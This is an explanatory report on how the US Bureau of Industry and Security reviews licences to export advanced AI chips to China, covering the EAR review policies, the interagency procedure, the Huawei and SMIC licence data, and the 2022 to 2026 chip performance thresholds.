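# Case-by-case review of licences to export AI chips to China

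## How the United States decides an application to export chips

A company that wants to sell advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips to China must first get a US export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. These chips perform the calculations needed to train and run AI systems, and the American company Nvidia is their best-known designer. Before 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar power to China. On 15 January 2026, it switched to case-by-case review for these chips, in which officials weigh each application on its facts with no presumption for or against approval.

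Case-by-case review lets officials approve one buyer and refuse another, or become stricter as relations with China change. It also makes decisions harder for exporters to predict. The U.S. Congress addressed this kind of uncertainty in the 1979 statute that governed exports before the present law, making it national policy to "minimize uncertainties in export control policy".

Most of the current law is in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018, which gives BIS its main powers, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the detailed rules that BIS writes under that Act. The EAR determine which goods, destinations, users and uses need a licence. China is in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, and many of the strictest chip provisions apply to that group and to Macau.

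### The licence requirement and the review policy

An export control has two parts, which news reports often treat as one. A licence requirement bars an export without a licence but doesn't determine whether the government will grant one. A licence review policy is the published starting point from which officials judge an application. Section 742.6 of the EAR (*Regional stability* in the online eCFR) lists the exports that need a licence in paragraph (a) and sets out the policies for reviewing applications in paragraph (b).

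BIS mainly uses three policies to review licence applications. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse it. Under case-by-case review, they start with no presumption either way. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the licence unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve it.

One provision of section 742.6 applies all three review policies to the same goods, which include some quantum-computing technology. Every one of these exports needs a licence. BIS presumes approval for three groups of favoured countries, presumes denial for China and the other countries in groups D:1 and D:5, and reviews applications for everywhere else case by case. The buyer's nationality can matter as much as the place of delivery. For high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, BIS presumes approval of a delivery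 to China if the receiving company has both its headquarters and its ultimate parent outside China, Macau and the other embargoed countries. It presumes denial of other deliveries to China.

The EAR also contains a flat "policy of denial", which covers, for example, certain spacecraft items bound for China. An applicant can in principle overcome a presumption of denial, but neither section 742.6 nor section 742.4, on national security, specifies how much evidence that takes.

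The January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), changed only the review policy, so exporting an H200 to China still required a licence. The bureau nevertheless expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they do not face a presumption of denial. A review policy therefore affects trade even before officials review an application, by influencing whether companies apply.

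### From filing to decision

Most of the procedure comes from Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), which gave the Departments of Defense, State and Energy the authority to review any export licence application that Commerce receives. In a message accompanying the order, President Clinton described it as a way to make licensing "more efficient and transparent for exporters" while protecting national security (*House Document 104-142*, Clinton, 1995). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written the order's steps into part 750 of the EAR, *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*.

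The exporter files electronically and pays no fee, because Congress forbade fees in ECRA. The application identifies the goods, the parties and the intended use. Some goods require extra documents. For the H200, the exporter must certify, among other things, that US customers will not face a shortage and that an independent laboratory will test the chips. The review period starts when BIS registers the application by entering it into its processing system. If a defect prevents registration and BIS cannot reach the applicant to correct it, BIS returns the application without starting the review period.

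BIS then has nine days for initial processing. It checks that the exporter has classified the goods correctly, asks for missing information, and returns the application if the export needs no licence. It may decide the case itself, and part 750 directs it to do so "to the maximum extent possible". Otherwise it sends the file to all the reviewing agencies at once. An agency that does not want to see a certain type of application can tell BIS so through a standing "delegation of authority".

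Under Part 750, Defense is mainly concerned with goods controlled for national security and regional stability, State with a wider list that includes both, and Energy with nuclear proliferation. The EAR's special provisions on AI chips fall under regional stability, so they most clearly concern Defense and State, though Energy may review applications too.

A reviewing agency has 10 days to ask for information missing from the file and 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. An agency that recommends denial must give reasons and cite both the statute and the regulation it relies on. If an agency misses the 30-day deadline, the rules treat it as having no objection to whatever BIS decides.

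When the agencies disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, a body of officials from the four departments. The Secretary of Commerce appoints its chair, who considers the recommendations and decides alone. An agency that objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, whose members rank as assistant secretaries, and from there to the Export Administration Review Board, where the department heads sit. Both bodies decide by majority vote. An agency that loses at the Board can appeal to the President.

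| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial processing and referral | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, State, Energy | 30 | 39 |
| Decision on a disagreement | Chair of the Operating Committee | 14 | 53 |
| First appeal | Dissenting agency | 5 | 58 |
| Majority vote | Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 | 69 |
| Second appeal | Head of the dissenting agency | 5 | 74 |
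| Majority vote | Export Administration Review Board | 11 | 85 |
| Appeal to the President | Head of the dissenting agency | 5 | 90 |

The government must resolve an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, which is the sum of the separate time limits. The order sets no deadline for the President.

This arrangement gives Commerce more influence over the first decision than over appeals. A Commerce appointee makes the first decision on any dispute, and that decision is final unless another agency appeals within five days. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must make that appeal, and the head of the department must make the next one. A mid-level analyst at Defense who thinks a sale is dangerous therefore needs increasingly senior officials to take up the case. Once they do, Commerce has one vote among several. The range of arguments also widens, because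 the order directs the Board to consider the domestic economy alongside foreign policy, national security and the spread of weapons.

The 90-day limit also excludes some delays. The count stops while the applicant answers questions and during any delay the applicant agrees to. It can also stop while US officials abroad check that the buyer is genuine and reliable, while the State Department seeks assurances from the buyer's government, and while the US government consults other governments as an agreement requires. An application can therefore take much longer than three calendar months without breaching the limit, as measured processing times show. A reviewing agency's failure to respond counts against that agency, but part 750 does not treat a missed deadline as an approval.

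Congress set a more ambitious target in ECRA. Under the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* and the licensing section that follows it, the Secretary of Commerce "should make best efforts" to decide applications generally within 30 days. Congress labelled this passage a "sense of Congress", a non-binding statement of opinion, and used the same label for its view that licensing should follow Executive Order 12981. The binding text provides only for the participation of appropriate agencies "as appropriate", prompt decisions, and openness to applicants about the status of their case and the reasons for a denial. A later President could therefore change the committees and the timetable by a new order, as long as those general duties remained in place.

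### The possible results

An approval covers the goods, uses and parties named in the application, up to a stated quantity and dollar value, and generally lasts four years. It often comes with conditions. The exporter must send these in writing to the buyers they apply to and, if the licence requires it, collect written acknowledgements. An official who would vote against an unrestricted sale may accept one subject to reporting, inspections or limits on resale.

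BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke any licence, in whole or in part, without notice. It can stop a shipment, and it can order goods already at sea to be returned or unloaded at a port of call. If the exporter concealed a material fact, the licence is void from the day of issue.

BIS denies an application in two steps. Within five days of its decision, it sends the applicant a letter stating that it intends to deny. The letter gives the legal basis, the name of an official who can discuss the case, and any changes that would lead BIS to reconsider. It gives the specific reasons for the decision only as far as national security and foreign policy permit. The applicant has 20 days to respond. The denial becomes final 45 days after the letter unless BIS announces by then that it has changed its mind. The applicant then has another 45 days to appeal within the department.

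BIS can also return a registered application without action when it cannot correct a deficiency that is crucial to processing it. BIS notifies the exporter of the problem and how to fix it. If the exporter files again, BIS treats the application as new and restarts the processing time. After a return, the exporter has neither a licence nor a denial to appeal.

### The criteria and their loose words

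The tests for deciding an application are in part 742, the *Control Policy* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Section 742.4 covers goods that the United States controls for national security, and section 742.6 covers goods it controls for regional stability, including AI chips. Many goods fall under more than one control, and BIS issues a licence only if the application meets every policy that applies.

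Under section 742.4, reviewers generally look at:

- the kinds and quantities of goods
- their military or civilian uses
- whether buyers can freely obtain comparable goods abroad
- the destination, the final users and the intended use.

Officials can reach opposite conclusions about an AI chip sale by considering foreign availability alone. An official who rates China's own chips highly may see little harm in the sale, while one who thinks they are scarce or inferior will conclude that it gives China a lot it could not otherwise get.

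For China, the section also requires officials to assess the risk that the goods will reach a military user or be put to a military use. The general policy is to approve applications for civil users with civil uses, but there is a presumption of denial for goods that would make a "material contribution" to weapons systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) added the material-contribution test to this section in October 2020, along with a list of factors. In the current text, those factors are whether the goods suit their stated use; how much they matter to the importing country's weapons; whether any party is a military user or takes part in military activities; how reliable the parties are; whether government policies support diverting civilian imports to military use; and how effective the importing country's export controls are.

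Several of these words leave the decision open. The factors are "among those" that officials will consider, so others may count, and none has a set weight. "Material", "appropriateness" and "reliability" have no numerical thresholds. Two of the factors, government policies on diversion and the quality of national export controls, describe the country rather than the buyer, so a Chinese company cannot change them, though it can improve its own security and record.

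A Chinese online retailer might want chips to recommend products to shoppers. The user and the use are civil, which favours approval, but a reviewer who gives more weight to the Chinese government's ability to redirect the chips could recommend denial. The text supports either recommendation and does not settle which is right.

Supplement No. 7 to part 742 lists the weapons systems that the China test mainly concerns. Some entries set numerical thresholds. A battle tank weighs at least 16.5 metric tons and carries a gun of at least 75 millimetres, and a warship generally displaces at least 750 metric tons. The entry on command, control, communications, computer, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance systems has no such thresholds and covers systems that support commanders or that collect, process or analyse information about foreign countries. A powerful general-purpose chip plainly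 could serve in such a system, but its contribution to a tank is harder to show. The list is open-ended, because section 742.4 covers systems "such as, but not limited to" those in the supplement.

Section 742.6 sets an even looser test. Reviewers ask whether an export "could contribute directly or indirectly to any country's military capabilities" in a way that would upset a region's military balance, contrary to US foreign policy interests. The words "could" and "indirectly" cover more exports than "would" and "material" do. The requirement that the export upset the military balance narrows the test, because a single shipment of chips seldom does so. This requirement restrains officials less if they consider the combined effect of all the shipments they expect to follow, rather than one shipment alone.

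Under a specific paragraph of the same section, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews an application to export AI chips to China case by case if the chip falls below two performance limits and the exporter supplies the certifications. Otherwise, it presumes denial. BIS called this policy "discretionary" in its explanation of the 2026 rule. The paragraph also provides that it prevails when an application meets the criteria of more than one policy, whereas under section 742.4 the most restrictive policy prevails. The two instructions conflict for any product that falls under both sections. A lawyer for an exporter would probably argue that the chip paragraph governs because it is newer and more specific.

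Congress set one ground for refusal in ECRA, which directs the Secretary to provide for the denial of any export that would have a "significant negative impact" on the US defence industrial base. The statute defines this as a reduction in the supply of US-made goods that the government is likely to buy for national security, in US production of goods that grew out of federally funded defence research, or in the employment of people whose skills such production needs. The exporter must supply the information for this assessment. Officials still have to predict the effect of the sale, but they must refuse the licence if they find that the sale would have a significant negative impact.

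### How the rules measure a chip

The performance limits are much more precise than the criteria. The first uses total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines how many operations a chip performs each second with the length of the numbers on which it performs them. The technical notes to entry 3A090 of the control list, the entry for AI chips, define it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

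MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The factor of 2 counts these two arithmetic steps. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, and the calculation adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip.

A chip that performs 1,000 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 1,000 × 8 = 16,000. If it runs at half that rate on 16-bit numbers, which take more work, the result is 2 × 500 × 16, again 16,000. Because the formula multiplies by bit length, a designer can't make a chip appear twice as powerful by quoting its speed on shorter numbers. If the results differ between number formats, the highest one counts.

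Case-by-case review is open to chips with a TPP below 21,000. The imaginary chip would meet this requirement. At 8 bits, it would reach the limit if it performed about 1,313 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second. A chip's total DRAM bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, must also be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Bandwidth matters because a fast processor that waits for data does less useful work than its TPP would indicate.

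These figures determine which review policy applies. A company can compute them before it designs a chip, and they are the most predictable part of the system. But the government may still refuse a licence for a chip just below both limits after case-by-case review, and an application for a chip above them faces a presumption of denial rather than an absolute ban.

### Where the law leaves officials free

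The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to publish a draft of a new rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones before the rule takes effect. Except in certain penalty proceedings, Congress exempted BIS's work under ECRA from the Act's sections on rulemaking and court review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). The January 2026 rule therefore took effect on the day it was published, with no opportunity for public comment.

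The practical argument for the exemption is that advance notice of a stricter rule would give foreign buyers time to stockpile. The drawback is that companies may learn of a change only when it already binds them, and BIS hears fewer objections before it acts. The President must still notify one committee in each chamber of Congress before amending the EAR and explain the reasons.

The same section prevents an exporter from challenging a refusal by BIS under the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. Those provisions ordinarily let a company ask a judge to set aside a federal decision as arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. Clinton stated in Executive Order 12981 that it creates no right to judicial review, so an exporter also cannot sue under it when an agency breaks the order's timetable.

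A company may still claim in court that an official violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside the statute, since neither claim depends on the Administrative Procedure Act. Such claims are difficult to win, and they do not cover the ordinary complaint that officials weighed the facts badly. To prepare for litigation, BIS issued a 2020 rule, which appears in Visual Compliance's *information sharing for purposes of judicial review* (2020), on how the government may give classified evidence privately to a court reviewing action under the EAR. Secret evidence makes the claims even harder to win, because the company may not see what it has to rebut.

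BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company. ECRA's section on additional authorities allows the Secretary to inform persons "individually by specific notice" that an export needs a licence. Exporters call this notice an "is informed" letter. The recipient then needs a licence for the exports the letter specifies, even though no published rule has changed. BIS can thus respond within days to a new chip or a suspect buyer. The recipient may need a licence even for a product it built to comply with the published limits. Competitors that received no letter may not know that the requirement exists.

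This power affects whether an exporter needs a licence, whereas case-by-case review applies after the exporter has applied for one. An exporter can therefore be unsure both whether it needs a licence and whether it will get one.

### What the public can learn

Under the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, the government must withhold information about licence applications from the public, including the application, the licence itself and the decision. Licensing decisions therefore do not build up into a body of published precedent, as court judgments do. The rule overrides the Freedom of Information Act, under which people can request federal records. The Secretary of Commerce may still release information after determining that doing so is in the national interest.

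The secrecy protects companies as well as the government. In a case reproduced by Justia, under the earlier export statute, Commerce refused to identify licence holders. It had obtained the information under assurances of confidentiality, and it argued that the names, combined with other available facts, could reveal competitively significant information. Rivals might use the records to work out a company's customers and sales. But the same rule prevents an applicant from finding out how BIS treated a recent, similar sale. A large exporter can learn from the results of its own many applications, which gives it an advantage over a newcomer. The rule does not forbid companies to announce their own licences, so what the public learns depends heavily on what they choose to disclose.

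Congress has better access to licence information. The chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can obtain it on request. The committee and its members may not disclose confidential material unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. Publication therefore requires a decision by either the Secretary or a full committee.

The U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) also requires the Secretary to report to two committees every year, subject to available funding. The report covers applications to export to companies in the embargoed countries that are on either BIS's Entity List or its list of military end users. The Entity List names foreign parties to which exports need a licence that BIS often refuses. For each application, the report gives the applicant,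 the goods, the end user, an estimated value and the decision. Everything except the aggregate statistics is kept secret. Applications for H200 chips under case-by-case review should not appear in the report, because an exporter qualifies for that review only by confirming that the sale involves no party on the Entity List and no military end user.

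## Licences to supply Huawei and SMIC, 2019 to 2024

Before the rules on AI chips, the largest test of official discretion over technology sales to China involved Huawei, which makes telecommunications equipment, phones and computers, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker. Both were on the Entity List, but officials approved most applications to supply them in the period for which Congress released figures.

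### The two listings

BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. The main ground in BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) is a 13-count federal indictment. Prosecutors alleged that Huawei had caused goods, technology and banking services to go from the United States to Iran without the Treasury licence that sanctions law requires, and had conspired to obstruct the Treasury office that administers those sanctions. BIS listed the affiliates because it expected Huawei to use them to evade the restrictions. These grounds concern Huawei's conduct. The licence requirement covered everything subject to the EAR, however ordinary, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial.

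BIS eased the restrictions with a temporary general licence, which let suppliers maintain networks and phones already in use without applying for individual licences. It renewed the licence for short periods until August 2020, then let most of it lapse. BIS conceded in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) that short renewals created "unneeded burdens" for industry and government.

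The August 2020 rule also tightened control over goods made abroad. Suppliers needed a licence for many foreign products made with American technology, software or equipment if Huawei was a party to the deal, or if the product would go into something Huawei made or bought. BIS would review applications for these goods case by case if the item could support equipment "at only below the 5G level", such as 4G phones, and would presume denial for the rest.

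An industry association had asked BIS to go further and exempt older kinds of chip. BIS rejected the request because the government wanted to review every transaction for security concerns, so a supplier of 4G parts still had to apply, and officials could refuse the licence. BIS designed its 2026 policy for the H200 the same way.

The published policy did not extend the concession to goods made in the United States. When another commenter asked BIS to confirm that it would license non-sensitive American goods with clear foreign equivalents, BIS replied that the presumption of denial applied. BIS's *Huawei Entity List Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020), updated that December, also described the policy simply as a presumption of denial. Yet in a statement accompanying licence data, BIS (2023) wrote that the policies for some well-known companies "are not simply presumptions of denial".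 BIS's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) went further and described the policies for both Huawei and SMIC, set in 2019 and 2020, as case-by-case review. A supplier that relied on Huawei's published entry could have given up on a sale that a better-informed competitor obtained a licence to make.

The procedure for changing the list may help explain this gap. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, adds companies by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to modify an entry. Officials who want to soften a listing will usually find it easier to approve individual licences than to change the entry.

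BIS listed SMIC and ten related companies on 18 December 2020. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) cites evidence of dealings between SMIC and companies of concern in China's military industry. It also cites China's doctrine of "military-civil fusion", which blurs the line between civilian and military technology. This time BIS's published policy distinguished between goods from the start, presuming denial for those "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below and promising case-by-case review of everything else. The nanometre figure labels a generation of manufacturing technology, with smaller figures for more advanced generations.

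BIS did not define "uniquely required". *The New "Uniquely Required" Standard of U.S. Export Licensing Policy for SMIC* (2021), by the law firm Orrick, reasoned that the words, read literally, cover only goods that work at 10 nanometres and below and at no other size. A machine that can make chips at both 14 and 7 nanometres would then escape the presumption of denial. A senior BIS official gave industry representatives the same interpretation, but on another occasion told them that the phrase included goods that could also be used at larger sizes, in which case the machine would face the presumption. Orrick added that other agencies might apply a presumption of denial to all exports to SMIC, or simply reject them case by case.

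### The 2021 licence data

On 9 November 2020 Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked BIS for licensing data on every listed Chinese company. BIS responded on 18 May 2021 with data on Huawei and SMIC only, according to a timeline in *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (McCaul, 2023). The full committee used its power to disclose confidential licence records and released the data on 21 October 2021.

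The figures run from 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021, a little over five months. SMIC was on the Entity List for only the last four. The law firm Foley Hoag set out the results in Mondaq's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*:

| | Huawei | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 169 | 206 |
| Approved | 113 ($61.4 billion) | 188 ($41.9 billion) |
| Returned without action | 48 ($29.8 billion) | 17 ($1.2 billion) |
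| Denied | 2 ($57.4 million) | 1 ($57.4 million) |
| Approvals as a share of all applications | 67% | 91% |
| Approvals as a share of approvals and denials | 98% | 99% |

The Reuters article *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods* (Freifeld and Alper, 2021) put the approval rate for licences to supply Huawei at 69%. That figure is consistent with counting the 163 applications with a recorded outcome and excluding the six without one.

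How returned applications are counted makes a much larger difference to the approval rate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee stated in *McCaul Oversight Request Examines Effectiveness of New BIS Rules* that BIS had denied less than 1% of applications. BIS did deny only three of 375, but it returned another 65, which also left the suppliers without a licence. Foley Hoag suggested that some of these applicants had failed to supply information, while others may have withdrawn after opposition from BIS. In the second case, officials stopped a sale without recording a denial. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns in *BIS Best Data Practices* that including or excluding returns can skew an approval rate. For Huawei, the choice moves the rate by about 30 percentage points.

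Most of the approved licences, 105 of 113 for Huawei and 149 of 188 for SMIC, covered goods that ordinarily need no licence for China. Some of these goods were still important to the buyer, because BIS noted that nearly half of the goods in these lightly controlled classes were semiconductors. The other eight Huawei licences and 39 SMIC licences covered goods under stricter controls, mostly in electronics and materials processing.

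The one denied application for SMIC was worth $57,408,000, and the two for Huawei were worth $57,408,002 together. The amounts nearly match, probably because one application named both companies and appears in both sets of figures. If the same happened with approvals, adding the two sets together counts some licences twice.

### Why a licence's value overstates shipments

Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* put the approvals at 301 licences worth almost $103 billion. A licence's value is the exporter's estimate of what it hopes to sell over the usual four-year term, so the total does not represent five months' trade. If suppliers had shipped everything the Huawei licences allowed, spread evenly over four years, sales would have been about $15 billion a year.

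Actual sales were probably well below that. The Commerce Department told Freifeld and Alper that exporters use around half of all licences. A buyer may cancel an order or choose another supplier, and two companies competing for one contract may each obtain a licence for the full amount.

The rule on foreign-made goods raises the totals further, because it requires licences for goods that Huawei never receives. In an example from BIS, an American company needs a licence to sell test equipment to a foreign manufacturer if it knows that the manufacturer will use the equipment to make parts for Huawei's products, even though the equipment stays in the manufacturer's factory. A sale also needs a licence when a listed company is only an intermediary.

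These reasons also apply to the value of refused applications. Between 2018 and 2023, officials decided 3,934 applications involving listed Chinese companies of all kinds. They approved 2,641, worth about $335 billion, and denied, revoked or returned 1,293, worth $545 billion. Approvals therefore made up two-thirds of the applications but only 38% of their total value. Large applications evidently fared worse than small ones, which does not suggest that approval was automatic. But exporters can refile returned applications, so the $545 billion may count some proposed sales more than once.

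### The revocations of May 2024

The American chip designer Qualcomm obtained a licence to sell 4G chips to Huawei in late 2020. According to Light Reading's *US shuts Qualcomm door after Huawei has bolted*, the licence kept Huawei's phone business going after new US restrictions cut its in-house chip division off from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. One estimate put Qualcomm's sales under the licence at about $1.2 billion by 2024. MediaTek, a Taiwanese competitor, had no such licence. Qualcomm's licence did not cover 5G chips, so it became less valuable as customers moved to 5G phones.

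Suppliers already had some reason to doubt that approvals would continue. Mohawk Global's *Trump Administration Revokes Licenses for Huawei Suppliers* reports that the first Trump administration revoked certain licences held by Huawei's suppliers, including Intel, before it left office. In March 2023 McCaul wrote to BIS to ask whether it had stopped issuing Huawei licences without publishing a change. His letter appears in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Demands Clarification Huawei Licensing Policy*.

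In April 2024 Huawei introduced a laptop, the MateBook X Pro, with an Intel processor and AI features. Republican members of Congress criticised the Commerce Department for allowing Intel to supply the chip, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Imposes Further Sanctions, Revoking Intel and Qualcomm’s License to Supply Chips* (2024). On 7 May, the department told Intel and Qualcomm that it was revoking licences with immediate effect. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the laptop prompted the decision.

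The public learned the details from the companies' reports to investors. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice to the US securities regulator, refers to "consumer-related items" and "a customer in China" without naming Huawei. Intel kept its quarterly revenue forecast of $12.5 billion to $13.5 billion but now expected to finish below the midpoint. It did not state how much revenue it would lose, and it still expected to grow over the full year.

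Qualcomm's notice, quoted in eeNews Europe's *Intel, Qualcomm confirm immediate US ban on IC sales to Huawei*, was more specific. It named Huawei's device business and its affiliates and listed the products as 4G chips and certain others, including Wi-Fi products. Fox Business' *US blocks some Intel, Qualcomm exports to China over Beijing's objections* reported that Qualcomm left its forecast for the quarter unchanged. According to Sun (2024), Qualcomm's annual report later put revenue from Huawei at about $560 million for the financial year ending in September 2024.

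Both companies could absorb the immediate loss. The lack of warning was a bigger problem for anyone planning a product around a licensed customer. Qualcomm lost its licence even though it had kept to the boundary officials had drawn between 4G and 5G. Two months later, BIS reported that it had revoked eight Huawei licences since the start of the year. Officials had become stricter in applying the Huawei policy, but BIS still described it as the one set in 2019 and 2020.

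### A working filter or an emptied listing

A former senior Commerce official from the Trump administration defended the licensing policy, telling Freifeld and Alper that it had kept leading-edge technology from Huawei and SMIC without needlessly harming other American exports. The approved items included exercise equipment, office furniture and touchpad sensors, which BIS gave as examples of goods that do not threaten security or that China can easily buy elsewhere. Refusing them would cost American suppliers sales and do little to slow Huawei. The applications also gave officials information about Huawei's purchases that they would not otherwise have had.

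The approval rates that critics rely on exclude sales that suppliers never proposed. Companies tend to apply for sales they expect officials to approve, so the rate can be high even when the policy is strict.

McCaul and other critics judge the listings by how much trade continued, and consider a blacklist ineffective if officials deny fewer than 1% of applications. Senator Marco Rubio called the licences "waivers" and asked President Biden to explain them. This complaint is stronger for Huawei, whose entry carried a presumption of denial, than for SMIC, whose entry provided for case-by-case review of most goods. For SMIC, critics object to the policy itself. McCaul argued in a letter in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Demands Commerce’s BIS Verify SMIC is Not Violating U.S. Export Controls* that the policy's narrow wording risked producing few if any restrictions.

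The two sides disagree partly because the listings could serve two aims. One is to deny China particular technologies, which a licence for 4G chips or office chairs does not undermine. The other is to weaken a company that the government considers hostile, and any profitable sale helps that company survive. BIS listed Huawei for its conduct, which fits the second aim, but then sorted applications to supply it by technology, which fits the first.

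The Qualcomm licence is the best evidence for the critics. It excluded 5G chips, as officials intended, but it supported Huawei's phone business in the years before Huawei returned to the 5G market in 2023 with its own Kirin chips. This does not prove that Huawei would have failed without the licence, and refusal might have pushed the company towards its own designs sooner. There is even less evidence for SMIC, because the released figures give only broad classes of goods and do not show whether a licensed machine went to an old production line or an advanced one.

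By July 2024 BIS was calling country-wide controls, which set clear lines by technical capability, "more durable and effective" than relying solely on restrictions on named companies and case-by-case licence reviews. It had introduced such controls for advanced AI chips in October 2022.

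## The presumption of denial for AI chips, 2022 to 2024

BIS first restricted AI chips through private letters to two companies. Six weeks later it published a rule that defined the restricted chips by numerical limits and set a presumption of denial for any application to export them to China.

### The letters of August 2022

On 26 August 2022 the US government informed Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its A100 chip, or the forthcoming H100, to China, Hong Kong or Russia. The requirement took effect at once and also covered systems containing these chips, and any later Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia disclosed the requirement in a notice to investors, which ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* quotes. Nvidia's rival AMD received a similar letter and concluded that it could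 no longer ship its MI250 to China without a licence but could still ship the older MI100.

These were "is informed" letters, a tool that BIS rarely used, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Global Trade & National Security's Trade Matters Newsletter September 2022* (2022). The newsletter traced the power to section 744.21 of the EAR, under which BIS can require a licence when it sees an "unacceptable risk" of military use or diversion. Although the power concerns military use, the letter to Nvidia restricted chip sales to every customer in China, including civilian ones.

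Two days before the letter, Nvidia had forecast sales of $5.9 billion for the quarter. Converge Digest reported that about $400 million of that was potential sales to China that might now need a licence. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* added that the letter might stop Nvidia from finishing the H100, because the company did some of the development work in China. Within about a week, the government authorised the exports needed for that work. It published no rule when it imposed the restriction on Nvidia or when it loosened it.

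### The October 2022 rule

BIS released its rule on 7 October 2022, and the chip provisions took effect two weeks later. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding up both directions and all connections except those to its working memory.
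- The number of operations it performed each second, in trillions, multiplied by their bit length, came to 4,800 or more.

The second figure is an early version of TPP. BIS evidently set both limits with the A100 in mind. That chip performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 4,992 when multiplied by the bit length, and its links to other chips run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

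The rule also applied to chips made abroad with American technology or software. Without that provision, it would not have covered its main target, Nvidia's AI chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan.

BIS gave mainly military reasons. It said China was using advanced computing to make faster and more accurate military decisions, to plan and supply operations, and to run autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It also cited the design and testing of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. BIS argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion made it harder to tell which goods would end up with the military. This argument favours a rule for the whole country, because officials gain little by examining buyers one at a time if they can't tell a civilian buyer from a military one.

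One commenter objected that China's military relies mainly on older chips made in China, which US controls hardly affect. BIS conceded in 2023 that some Chinese weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but said that hypersonic missiles do, as do the supercomputers that help design weapons of mass destruction.

The exceptions to the presumption of denial were narrow. BIS promised case-by-case review only for chipmaking equipment going to factories in China whose owners had their headquarters in the United States or certain partner countries. It would consider the level of the technology and the factory's customers and compliance plans. AI chips did not qualify for this review. Exporters could still repair equipment and update software that they had lawfully sold earlier, and could supply US government agencies. Until April 2023, a temporary general licence also let companies that were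 not from China or another country of concern assemble, test and distribute chips in China for customers elsewhere.

BIS nevertheless expected the new requirements for chips, computers and related software and technology to bring in 1,600 more licence applications a year. A company may still apply if it has no other lawful way to make a sale.

### The A800 and the H800

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by lowering just one figure. In November 2022 it introduced the A800 for China, a version of the A100 with the same calculating power but with links to other chips that ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. In early 2023 it followed with the H800, a Chinese version of the H100 with links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The H800 kept a processing figure of 15,832, more than three times the limit, and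 still needed no licence under the chip thresholds.

Nvidia had to make the reduction permanent because the BIS limit covered any chip "programmable to have" the higher speed. A software lock that a buyer could remove would not have been enough. Nvidia said that customers could not reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit.

The slower links mattered mainly for training large AI models. Developers divide this work among thousands of chips, which repeatedly exchange their results. An exchange limited by link speed takes 2.25 times as long on an H800 as on an H100. If such exchanges take up 10% of a training run on H100s, and the chips sit idle during them, the same run on H800s would take 12.5% longer, a far smaller setback than losing the chip altogether.

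Skilled engineers could reduce it further by having the chips calculate while data was in transit. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

BIS also required a licence for many weaker chips if the exporter knew that they would go into a supercomputer in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops (100 thousand trillion calculations a second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. But AI developers mostly use shorter numbers, and an exporter might not know how a customer would arrange the chips.

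### The October 2023 limits

A year later, BIS announced that it had found chips outside the controls that offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In response, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) judged chips by their computing power alone. In the same document, BIS told one commenter that it was keeping link speed, but the new definition leaves it out, as the National Law Review noted.

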